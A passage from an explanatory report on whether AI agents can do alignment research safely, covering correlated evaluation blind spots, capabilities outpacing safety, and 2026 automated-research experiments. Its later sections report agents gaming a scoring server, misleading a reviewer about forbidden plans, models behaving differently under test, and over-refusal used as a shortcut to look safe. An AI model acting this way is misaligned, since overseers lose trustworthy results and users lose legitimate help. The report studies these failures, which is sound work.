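or one in ten billion. Now suppose that half of each check's misses come from a single blind spot that all the checks share. The blind spot hides the flaw from every check with probability s = 0.05. Otherwise each check misses it independently with probability q, where

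s + (1 − s)q = 0.1, so q ≈ 0.053

The chance that all ten miss the flaw is then

s + (1 − s)q¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about 5 per cent, which is 500 million times higher. Each check is exactly as accurate as before, so testing the checks one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference. More checks of the same kind hardly help either. Two of them miss the flaw together about 5.3 per cent of the time, and a hundred of them would still miss it 5 per cent of the time.

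The last column of the next table shows how this affects a safety assessment if people initially put the chance of a dangerous flaw at 20 per cent, the system passes all ten checks, and a system without the flaw would always pass.

| Share of each check's misses due to the blind spot | Chance that all ten checks miss the flaw | Chance of a flaw after ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 40 billion |
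| 1% | 0.1% | about 1 in 4,000 |
| 10% | 1% | about 1 in 400 |
| 50% | 5% | about 1 in 80 |

Even a small overlap in what the checks miss determines almost the whole result, and nobody knows how large the overlap is for real alignment research. Researchers can try to estimate it by planting known flaws and counting how often several checks miss the same one. But they can only plant flaws they have thought of, and the checks are least likely to miss those.

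Bowkis and colleagues list several sources of overlap. Copies of one model share weights, and even different models may have learned from similar data or from the same flawed reward signal. Human reviewers share biases, and whole fields share methods and assumptions. A developer could reduce the overlap by using models from different companies, or by requiring both experiments and proofs, as Resolution plans to do, but this wouldn't help against a mistake that everyone makes.

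Checking pairs of studies for overlap isn't enough, because studies can depend on each other as a group even when no two of them do. For example, if you toss two fair coins and record how each one lands and whether they match, any two of these three facts are independent, but together they determine the third. The overlap between studies can also change suddenly, for instance when a new agent gains an ability that many earlier studies assumed agents lacked.

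Readers of the summary that Bowkis and colleagues posted online recognised the problem from finance, where investors often lose money by treating connected risks as independent. One reader recalled how analysts priced bundles of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. They estimated how likely the loans were to default together using data from years when house prices had only risen. Each model was reasonable by the standards of the time, but all of them failed when prices fell. The reader doubted that a better way of combining the evidence would have helped, because nobody involved had a reason to question how the problem was framed.

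Basing the assessment on a few decisive studies instead of thousands would simplify the task. But if an agent chooses those studies, people have to trust its judgement of what matters.

### When an AI system designs the safety method

*Automation collapse*, an essay from 2024, argues that people would still have to show that a safety method is safe, even if a developer tried to avoid these difficulties by letting an AI system invent the method and then testing whether it works.

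The essay compares several ways of dividing the work between people and AI. People can design the method and let AI systems fill in details, such as labels for a model's internal features. Or an agent can design the method and train models with it, while people judge those models by tests whose results they understand. People can also check the agent's reasons for thinking the method is safe.

The essay's main argument is about people who rely on the tests alone, knowing that the resulting models passed but not why the method should work. To be as confident as they would be in a good method of their own, they need a reason to believe that the tests would catch any unsafe model the agent might produce. But if they have such a reason, the automated scheme has "collapsed" into a human one, because they have in effect designed a safety method themselves. That method consists of the agent, its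 environment and the tests, and the agent's inventions are details within it.

It therefore needs the same safety case as any other human method. A safety case is a structured argument that a system will avoid the harms people worry about, and the essay proposes that developers try to write it before the automated work begins. It would have to address several known problems. Each step of a long process may look safe even though the whole process is not, and people may make consistent mistakes that an agent's search will exploit. A developer could answer that the agent's search is too limited to find weaknesses in the tests, but would then have to explain in the safety case why the limit is strict enough.

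None of this rules out automation, which might still make the work much faster, but the essay suggests looking for a simpler scheme that would do the same job. For example, if the safety case assumes that an agent can find situations in which an unsafe model misbehaves, the developer might train one model to do only that, instead of letting an agent design whole experiments. A narrower scheme is easier to analyse and secure. It can also use a weaker model, which is less likely to be dangerously misaligned.

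Checking the agent's reasoning avoids the collapse but is hard. Suppose an agent reports that it has found a harmless-looking request to which a model responds badly. If it found the request by trying a vast number of paraphrases, the wording may be so unlikely in practice that it reveals little about the model's aims. The reviewer has to understand how the agent searched to judge what the result shows. A reader of the essay added that this approach also requires people to argue in advance that a person's acceptance of the agent's reasoning is good evidence that the reasoning is right.

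Anthropic has responded directly to Bowkis and colleagues, describing the work of its August 2026 agents as comparatively safe to automate because fixes are tested against an objective benchmark instead of being judged by a fallible person. This is a fair answer for choosing between fixes for a known fault. But *Automation collapse* describes this same arrangement, so the safety of the result depends on people's reasons for trusting the benchmark. Those reasons can be quite good for a fault that people can recognise, such as flattery, but nobody has a benchmark for whether a system is safe overall.

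### Deciding what counts as misaligned

A philosophical version of the objection concerns the evaluation of an AI system's values. Before anyone can test for misalignment, someone has to specify which behaviour is harmful, in what context, and whether a failed test reveals a fault in the model or in the rule. Agents can do much of the testing because they can compare a model's behaviour with a stated standard, but there is no further standard for checking the specification itself. An agent that refines the rules therefore partly determines the test results.

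To make sure that the agent is aligned before letting it refine the rules, people need to know what an aligned agent is like, which is part of what they wanted help with.

Scientists rely on results that they will never have the time or money to reproduce. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argues that this is reasonable because scientists can hold each other responsible. Nobody can hold an AI system responsible, so in her view people can rely on it only as they would on an instrument, and can't trust it as they would a colleague.

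Someone who still wants to delegate the specification could require less of an AI system than moral responsibility. General rules never settle every case, so officials need discretion to apply them sensibly in unusual cases. An AI system might earn limited trust if it could handle such cases predictably and people could find and correct its mistakes. Automating the evaluation of values may therefore still be possible, but the objection changes what developers have to establish first.

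These conditions are hard to confirm. If a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, people may not see the mistakes they need to correct. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 for this reason. Apollo's preliminary tests found no serious misalignment, but the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think the results were much evidence either way.

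### Teaching agents to make the difficult judgements

Bowkis and colleagues want developers to train agents that are reliable at the judgements people get wrong. They consider two alternatives to ordinary human feedback, which would teach the agents the same mistakes.

One approach is to train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill generalises. Some people expect this to happen by itself as developers train models on a growing number of checkable tasks, and models have become good at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing fairly well, so they can train models on it directly. Models' success at writing is therefore weak evidence about how they will do on tasks where human feedback is unreliable.

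Suppose developers want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which might teach it a lot about why models behave as they do. But if those tests miss some kind of dishonesty, the agent may learn to predict test results without learning to recognise honesty. To find out whether this had happened, the developers would have to judge the agent's experiments, which they couldn't do well in the first place. A theory that predicted how training generalises would help, and Timaeus is trying to develop one, but nobody has a good enough theory yet.

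The other approach is scalable oversight, which would improve the feedback itself. Developers can choose and train their judges more carefully, or make agents point out the decisions that matter most. Bowkis and colleagues expect these measures to help but not to be enough. More ambitious methods divide a difficult judgement into easier ones. A person might not be able to say whether Agent N+1 is scheming, but could consider how relevant an experiment on a weaker model is to that question. That is still a fuzzy judgement, and experts may disagree about it. Dividing the task helps only if people judge the parts better than they judge the whole, and nobody knows how often they do in alignment research.

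The separate answers also have to be combined. In a debate, one false step can refute a logical argument, so the judge may only need to check that step. A safety assessment instead combines many probabilities that depend on each other. In the example of the ten checks, a judge could correctly rate every check at 10 per cent and still misjudge the probability of all ten together by a factor of 500 million. Bowkis and colleagues say that no existing oversight method deals with this satisfactorily.

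They suggest experiments in which researchers know the right answer, much like the ones Carlsmith has in mind. For instance, researchers could have agents forecast connected events to test directly whether the agents handle dependence correctly.

Another proposal is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would read only these studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. Its accuracy would be the score. People would then have far less to review. But because the score rewards agreement with the original papers, the condensed studies could reproduce any mistake those papers share.

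### What defenders reply

Defenders of automated research can point out that human researchers also make systematic mistakes, would still have to make fuzzy judgements, and might have far less time to examine the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues accept that humans make mistakes, so their case depends on how agents' mistakes compare. They give plausible reasons to expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find and more correlated, but they don't measure either difference.

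A reader who replied to the summary thinks the paper exaggerates the danger of false confidence, because people who know that AI systems produce a lot of unreliable research will give that research less weight. Millions of AI-written papers might persuade them only as much as thousands of human ones. The main problem would then be that automation delivers much less progress than people would expect from the number of papers.

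Careful researchers will probably behave this way, but if the results share a mistake, giving each one less weight isn't enough, and researchers need to distrust the evidence as a whole. Suppose they assume that each of the ten checks misses a flaw 30 per cent of the time instead of 10. If they still treat the checks as independent, they will put the chance of ten misses at about six in a million, when it is really 5 per cent. To get 5 per cent this way, they would have to assume that each check misses the flaw 74 per cent of the time.

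Another reader, who verifies the safety of physical machines controlled by AI, thinks the difficult part is smaller than the paper suggests. Engineers in that field list the situations that matter, measure how many of them their tests have covered, and keep looking for kinds they have missed. Much of whether an AI system behaves acceptably could be measured this way. The reader concedes that good coverage doesn't show whether a test is relevant to alignment, and doesn't address how to combine connected evidence.

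The most practical reply is that people can automate part of the work and stay in charge. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* describes how Claude came to write almost all the research code at Anthropic during 2025, run standard experiments and read most of the transcripts. He expects automated researchers to emerge from many such small improvements, which would let developers adapt their safeguards along the way.

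Gradual change gives people more chances to notice problems, but it could also make them careless. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a blog post that reaches much the same conclusion as Bowkis and colleagues, raises this concern. Early successes may persuade people to hand over more of the research, even though they already miss errors in models' output and those errors will matter more later.

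Keeping people in charge also limits how much faster the research can go. In the 2023 interview with AXRP, Leike said developers would want to automate 99 or 99.9 per cent of the tasks to get a really large increase in output. At 99 per cent, people do one day's work in every 100, which they spend choosing directions, reviewing results and judging what they mean. A developer racing its competitors may not be willing to slow down to give them more time.

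## The case that automation helps capabilities more than safety

Automated alignment research could be sound and still come too late if the same kind of agents speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. People who expect this argue that automation is no substitute for slowing AI development. In their view, a developer that automates all its research without holding back capabilities could end up further behind on safety than if it had automated nothing.

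### Scores and second chances

A reader replying to Carlsmith's essay gave two reasons why capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research. First, capabilities researchers can ultimately check their progress against objective measures, such as the revenue that AI earns or, later, how many chips the world produces, while alignment researchers have to rely on human judgement, which may be faulty. Second, capabilities research can recover from failure, but a failed attempt to align a superintelligence may leave nobody able to try again.

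The reader concluded that this difference may be inherent to the two kinds of research, in which case no amount of effort on automated alignment would change it. If so, society would need norms or laws to hold capabilities back. Carlsmith replied that he basically agreed.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Team, explains the problem in terms of how safely researchers can get feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient is informative but may kill them, while testing it in a dish is safe but less informative. Someone who wants an AI system to make money can run tests between these extremes, letting it manage a virtual trading account, then a real one, and finally a whole company. Even the last test mostly risks money and legal trouble. When something is hard to judge directly, such as whether a research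 idea is good, the answer eventually shows up in profits or benchmark results.

In alignment, the equivalent of giving a drug to a patient is building a superintelligence and seeing whether it causes a catastrophe, so researchers can run only safer tests.

This contrast is much weaker for current models. Researchers can measure how often a model deceives its users, change the training and measure again, as Anthropic's agents did in August. So the disagreement is partly about how much researchers can learn about superhuman systems from such work. They should learn more if each generation of models closely resembles the last.

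### Ten research areas compared

*Will we get automated alignment research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to forecast which research AI will speed up first. Its author rated five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research on seven factors, then combined these ratings with ones from three AI models. A higher rating means the factor makes a speed-up more likely. The table shows the average for each group of five.

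| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Little dependence on computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| More routine engineering than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk from scheming | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Available training data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |

The weighted averages are 5.21 for safety and 6.45 for capabilities. The author expects most areas of capabilities research to become ten times faster before most areas of safety research do.

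The two factors with the most weight, feedback and computing power, nearly cancel out. Capabilities researchers get better feedback, but extra labour helps them less because they often have to wait for computing power. Doubling the weight on computing power would have shrunk the gap from 1.24 to about 0.15. The author spent about a week on the forecast and warns that the weights are very uncertain, so the scores are closer to one person's organised judgement than to a measurement.

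Scores also varied among the safety areas. Tests for dangerous capabilities scored 5.93, higher than improvements to pre-training (the first and largest stage of training a model), at 5.37. Alignment theory came last at 4.04, mainly because the author thinks it is very hard to tell whether a theory is making progress. Irving is more hopeful about automating theory, but he has in mind agents that prove theorems once people have chosen the definitions, whereas the low score reflects how hard it is to know whether the theorems matter.

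One reader of the post argued that capabilities research will lose some of its advantage in feedback. To find out whether a new model is better at week-long tasks, a developer has to run week-long tests or find a quicker substitute. Alignment researchers already use quick substitutes, because they can't wait to see whether a system seizes power. The objection is a good one for research on agents that work for long periods, but it doesn't apply to making training cheaper, and pre-training already has a quick measure in how well the model predicts text.

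### Tools that serve both purposes

Leike warned in 2022 that an automated alignment researcher could also speed up AI development in general. Simpler tools have the same problem. An agent that sets up training runs and finds bugs in experiments on honesty could do the same in experiments on coding skill. The Forum post calls for safety researchers to build such tools, but warns that several of them could speed up capabilities research by accident.

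Gillen's agent foundations team joined Resolution partly to speed up its own research. Before joining, he worried that the organisation's work on automation could contribute to AI capabilities and so reduce the time left to solve alignment. He writes that joining is not a moral or technical endorsement of everything else Resolution does, and that he expects the team to sometimes disagree with the organisation's priorities. Resolution plans to publish some of its discussions about this.

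For ordinary research tools, the danger is probably small. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its main internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, so it has little need for a non-profit's prompts. Resolution's hope of teaching models research taste is more of a concern, because AI companies' agents still lack it. A model that had learned to recognise promising questions in alignment might also recognise promising ways to make models more capable, though nobody knows how well taste would carry over from one to the other.

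### The promise as a reason to continue

Critics also worry that companies will use the promise of automated alignment to justify going ahead. A manager who expects AI to solve alignment later has less reason to slow down now. Africa expects OpenAI and Google DeepMind to catch up with Anthropic's use of automation. He thinks a race will follow, supported by a belief that alignment problems will stay easy to find and fix, even if developers find them late.

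It is hard to show that belief in automated alignment changes what companies do, because competition pushes them in the same direction. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause AI development, but argued that a pause by one company would mostly change who leads. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down. Either way, Anthropic's stated reason for continuing was its rivals. If that is the real reason, Anthropic would probably continue even if it lost faith in automated alignment.

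### What Anthropic's figures measure

Most of the available figures come from Anthropic, which may not be typical. In September 2026 it published an index of how much of its AI research and development (R&D) Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Claude "leads", it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

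Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

To build the index, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026 and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The index therefore depends on a model's judgement of its own role. It is evidence of how widely Anthropic uses agents for R&D, but weak evidence of how much faster the work goes. The headline figure of 26 per cent also combines all kinds of AI R&D, so Claude could lead a much larger share of the capabilities work than of the safety work, or the reverse.

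Anthropic also measured how it used its computing power between 13 and 20 July. About 6 per cent of the computing power for AI R&D went to safety, which here includes alignment, interpretability and evaluation. Safety's share of the computing power for AI-driven R&D was about 12 per cent.

These figures also imply that AI-driven work takes up about twice as large a share of safety's computing power as it does of the rest of R&D's. If AI-driven work used 10 of every 100 units of computing power, safety would get 1.2 of those 10 units and 6 of the 100 overall, so 20 per cent of its computing power would go to AI-driven work. For the rest of R&D, the figure would be 8.8 out of 94, or about 9 per cent. The ratio between the two would be the same whatever the size of the AI-driven part. Anthropic's safety researchers therefore don't seem to be slow to use agents, but safety projects involve fewer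 large training runs, and this alone could explain the difference.

Even so, AI-driven work on other R&D used about seven times as much computing power as AI-driven work on safety. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, so the ratio doesn't show how much effort safety gets. The figures also cover only one week in July, which may be unrepresentative. And computing power doesn't measure progress, since a study that uses little of it can matter more than one that uses a lot.

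In September Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

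The two findings are closer than they seem. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, it speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is still less than a doubling. But the estimates are uncertain, and the true factor could be above 2. According to thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set by its own safety policy.

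Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR's estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The same concern applies to anyone who publishes good methods for automating research.

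METR's report is the best evidence so far for the capabilities loop that Carlsmith described. In March, Barak could barely see the growth of capabilities bending upwards. METR measured only capabilities, so its report doesn't show that safety research is falling behind. METR could make its estimate because developers have many benchmarks for capabilities. Nobody has a comparable index of progress in alignment, so nobody could calculate whether Anthropic's safety research also doubled in speed.

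### Two attempts to buy time

In July 2026, about 1,300 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement warning that automated research could make AI capabilities grow faster than people can understand or control. Amodei signed it, as did the head of Safe Superintelligence and chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools to set the pace of automated AI development.

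The signatories wanted the option to buy time, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. They said competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. In *Import AI 467*, Clark calls this a giant collective action problem, meaning that everyone might prefer a slower pace but nobody gains by going first.

Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", urging companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety measures could catch up. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first. According to *אנתרופיק מציגה* in the Israeli newspaper Globes, Amodei's condition is that slowing down must not give up companies' commercial advantage or the lead of the United States, so a slowdown on his terms depends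 on what rivals do.

The responses showed how difficult that would be. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported slowing down but argued that companies could manage the pace themselves, and President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. METR's review of Anthropic ended in late October, too soon to show whether the essay had any effect.

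Irving wants more than either proposal. He thinks the better plan is not to build superintelligence yet, although he leads an organisation that automates alignment research. He would like governments to prepare for three levels of action. Each country could strengthen its own defences, for example against cyberattacks. Governments could impose short pauses before particularly dangerous training runs, which would give developers time to use safer methods even if these were two to ten times slower. Several countries could agree on a longer slowdown.

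He doesn't expect a pause to ruin the economy, because people have hardly begun to learn what existing models can do. He thinks people would still be finding better uses for them after ten years without training new ones. He also thinks an agreement among fewer than ten company heads and political leaders could slow development substantially. But he admits that the company heads don't want to hear the argument for slowing down on their own, so the small number of people involved may not make agreement much easier.

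### What automation does to the value of a delay

Irving's position is consistent because automation can make a delay more useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that aligning a superintelligence takes 10 years of research at human speed, and that developers working at human speed would build one in 6. If automation makes safety research a times faster and capabilities research c times faster, the delay needed is

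delay = 10/a − 6/c

| Speed of safety research | Speed of capabilities research | Years until superintelligence | Safety work done by then | Delay needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 of 10 years | 4 years |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 of 10 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 of 10 years | 3 years |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 of 10 years | 8 years |

The third row shows the outcome critics fear. Without a delay, researchers finish less of the safety work than they would if nothing were automated. But the delay they need is a year shorter, because automation lets them do two years' worth of safety research in each year of delay.

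AI companies will automate capabilities research whatever a safety organisation does, so the organisation can choose only between the last two rows. Of those, automating safety research is clearly better. Without a delay, it would backfire only if it helped capabilities research enough to more than double c, from 3 to above 6. That seems very unlikely for one non-profit, though less so for an AI company whose safety and capabilities teams share the same agents. Even then, the delay needed would be less than 5 years instead of 8.

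Google DeepMind makes a more optimistic assumption. According to *rohinmshah's Shortform*, its published approach to safety assumes that AI-driven safety work could match a large acceleration in capabilities. In the calculation, a and c would then rise together, which would keep safety research from falling further behind but wouldn't close the original gap.

The calculation treats all safety work alike. If agents speed up the experiments but not the conceptual research, the conceptual research stays at human speed and looks like the last row. The Forum post suggests ways to improve the balance, such as using each new model only for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. This combines automation with a short delay, and a company could adopt it on its own if it accepted the delay.

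People can support both a slowdown and automation, as Carlsmith and Irving do. But they disagree with the firmest advocates of delay, such as Gillen, about what to do if no slowdown comes. Carlsmith thinks a shortage of time makes AI labour more necessary. Gillen thinks most technical safety work will be of little use in that case, so he generally prioritises efforts to delay or stop the race. His team still does technical work because he sees some value in continuing to build the knowledge that alignment needs.

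Carlsmith and Irving may also disagree about when a slowdown should begin. Carlsmith's goal is an AI system that matches the best human alignment researchers, and the agents of 2026 don't match them. Anyone whose plan relies on such a system has a reason to let capabilities advance until it exists. Irving wants development to slow now and would use the time to get more research out of existing models, so it matters how much useful alignment research those models can already do.

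## Whether AI agents can produce useful alignment research

Agents have already done useful alignment research on problems where their work can be scored, but they have done much worse on questions where no score was available. Several groups ran experiments in 2026, in some cases testing the same model on both kinds of problem, which makes the limits of the agents' abilities easier to see.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

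In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, nine agents tried to help a strong pupil learn more from a weak teacher. The pupil's score was the share it closed of the gap between the teacher's performance and what the pupil could achieve by training on the correct answers. For example, if the teacher gets 60 per cent of questions right and the pupil could get 80 per cent with the correct answers, a pupil that reaches 70 per cent with the teacher's help scores (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5.

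In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher model with half a billion parameters and a pupil model with four billion. In the main task, the pupil had to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Each training run took less than two hours, so the agents could try many ideas. The agents never saw the correct answers, but they could send the pupil's predictions to a server for a score as often as they liked.

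Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best scored 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The two people had much less time: 112 hours if they worked eight hours a day, about a seventh of the agents' total. They also kept to existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about who has the better ideas, but it shows that $18,000 can now buy a lot of progress on a problem like this.

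Some of the agents' methods were quite simple. One that scored 0.93 rewarded the pupil for confident verdicts that didn't depend on which of the two answers came first. Another, which scored 0.75, checked whether the teacher had given the same label to examples that the pupil represents in similar ways internally, then trained the pupil only on the half of the examples that fitted best. Wen and colleagues had expected many of these directions to fail. They could still understand the methods, and checking one took them far less time than thinking of it would have.

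Anthropic then tried two of the best methods on other tasks. One scored 0.94 at judging maths answers and 0.47 at judging code, about double the human baseline for code. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the pupil worse on code. It relied heavily on the pupil's judgements before training, which were much weaker for code.

A trial on a commercial model was less successful. Wen and colleagues took a method that had scored 0.78 and used it to train Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production system. The test result improved by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. The method relies on the model's own preferences, and the researchers suspect they drew these out poorly. They also tried only one idea, so the failure isn't conclusive. But a high score in the original experiment shows only that a method works on two small models and one dataset, and the method may work much less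 well elsewhere.

Besides the maths shortcut described earlier, the agents found several other ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the coding task, some ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read off the result, so neither the teacher nor the pupil contributed anything. Others worked out which AI model had written each program and which models were usually right.

In one trick, the agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and resubmitting everything. If the score rose, the new answer was right, and if it fell, the old one was. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. They also trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random starting conditions, kept the one that did best by chance, and used it to train the next generation.

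Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones when the researchers tried to prevent them. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that used them. Limiting submissions worked only when the agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

Researchers often check for overfitting by testing a method on questions that differ from those in training, but this didn't catch all the shortcuts either. Here the test questions included harder programming problems, and some of the shortcuts worked on these too, presumably because the same patterns ran through the whole dataset. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

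### Training fixes for ten known faults

Anthropic's August experiment had stronger protection against such tricks and was closer to the everyday work of an alignment team. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to find a training method to reduce each of ten faults that public benchmarks can measure. For each fault, they chose a small open model with plenty of room for improvement.

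Four agents surveyed the published research, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent described a proposed method in a short paper before it had any results, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. A separate copy of Claude read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. If the method passed, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one processor, and a separate evaluator returned the scores without revealing the test questions.

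For each benchmark, the share of the safety gap that a method closes is

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

where 1 is a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, which means multiplying n shares together and taking the nth root. If a method closes 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 5 per cent on a third, the ordinary average is 55 per cent but the geometric mean is only 32 per cent. This made it hard for an agent to do well by fixing the fault on one benchmark and neglecting it on another.

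| Fault | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
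| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

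For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The researchers then applied the methods to larger models. For deception, a method that the agents developed on a model with 2 billion parameters also worked on one with 9 billion, about 4.5 times the size. For the other faults, the larger model was between 1.8 and 4.7 times the size of the original. No model had more than 14 billion parameters, so the test covers only a narrow range of sizes.

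The researchers also used Petri, an open-source auditing tool. One AI model invents a difficult situation and talks to the model under test, and a judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. In three-turn audits, the best method for prompt injection lowered the average rating from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86 per cent of the way to 1. The best method for deception lowered the average only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28 per cent of the way, although the agents had closed 82 per cent of the gap on the benchmarks.

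Chen and colleagues also found that a method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did about as well in the audit as the top-ranked method. The later part of the search may have improved the benchmark scores without making the model more honest. The researchers audited only four methods for each of two faults, so they don't draw a firm conclusion.

Using several benchmarks was important because a method could do well on one and fail on others. When the agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, their best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on it. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2 per cent of the gap on one and widened it by 12 per cent on the other.

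The methods probably also made the models somewhat worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues tested whether training had harmed the models' general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions, and rejected methods that made any of these significantly worse. But a drop in instruction-following counted as significant only if it exceeded about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following declined in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but if a rise were as likely as a fall, all ten would fall in only about one in a thousand such experiments.

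Refusing more requests is another easy way for a model to look safe. In a longer experiment, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten faults at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. Their highest-scoring method reached 48 on a combined measure, where 100 is perfect, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because the model had become too likely to refuse harmless requests. The best acceptable method scored 22. The reward model that Resolution's researchers corrected had a similar problem with refusals, so this isn't unique to automated research. But agents try so many methods that they are likely to find such a shortcut if nobody tests for it.

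Cheating was rare in the main experiment. A monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the records of all 1,601 proposed methods and confirmed cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten it created training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating.

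None of the methods Chen and colleagues report came from a cheating attempt. The agents' written reasoning, which the monitor could read, often described what they were doing. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, but warns that this monitoring might not work with future models.

### Agents against 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose training methods for seven of the ten faults. They had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had up to eight hours per idea. On all seven faults, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Running the model cost about $4 per agent per hour, excluding the processors used for training, while the human participants received $150 an hour.

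The agents had a large advantage because they could test an idea, look at the score and try again about 150 times per fault, while the people had to submit their ideas untested. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap over several runs, while six human proposals closed an average of 20 per cent. This compares the best methods from long searches with typical first attempts. Anthropic also says that its agents' best method did 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. That would mean the best human proposal closed around 70 per cent of the gap, which is a good result for an untested idea.

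Choosing the best of 150 methods also makes the agents look better than they are. If all 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had, hypothetically, a typical random error of 5 points, the highest score would be about 13 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. The tests on hidden benchmarks are more reliable because the best method wasn't chosen by its scores on them.

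Human ideas didn't make the agents more successful either. The researchers ran 30 searches that started from a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the results were similar. In another test, five agents that each received a different human idea explored more widely at first, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 attempts. On problems like these, agents may not need much guidance from experienced researchers. However, people had already chosen the faults and the benchmarks, the decisions that depend most on research taste.

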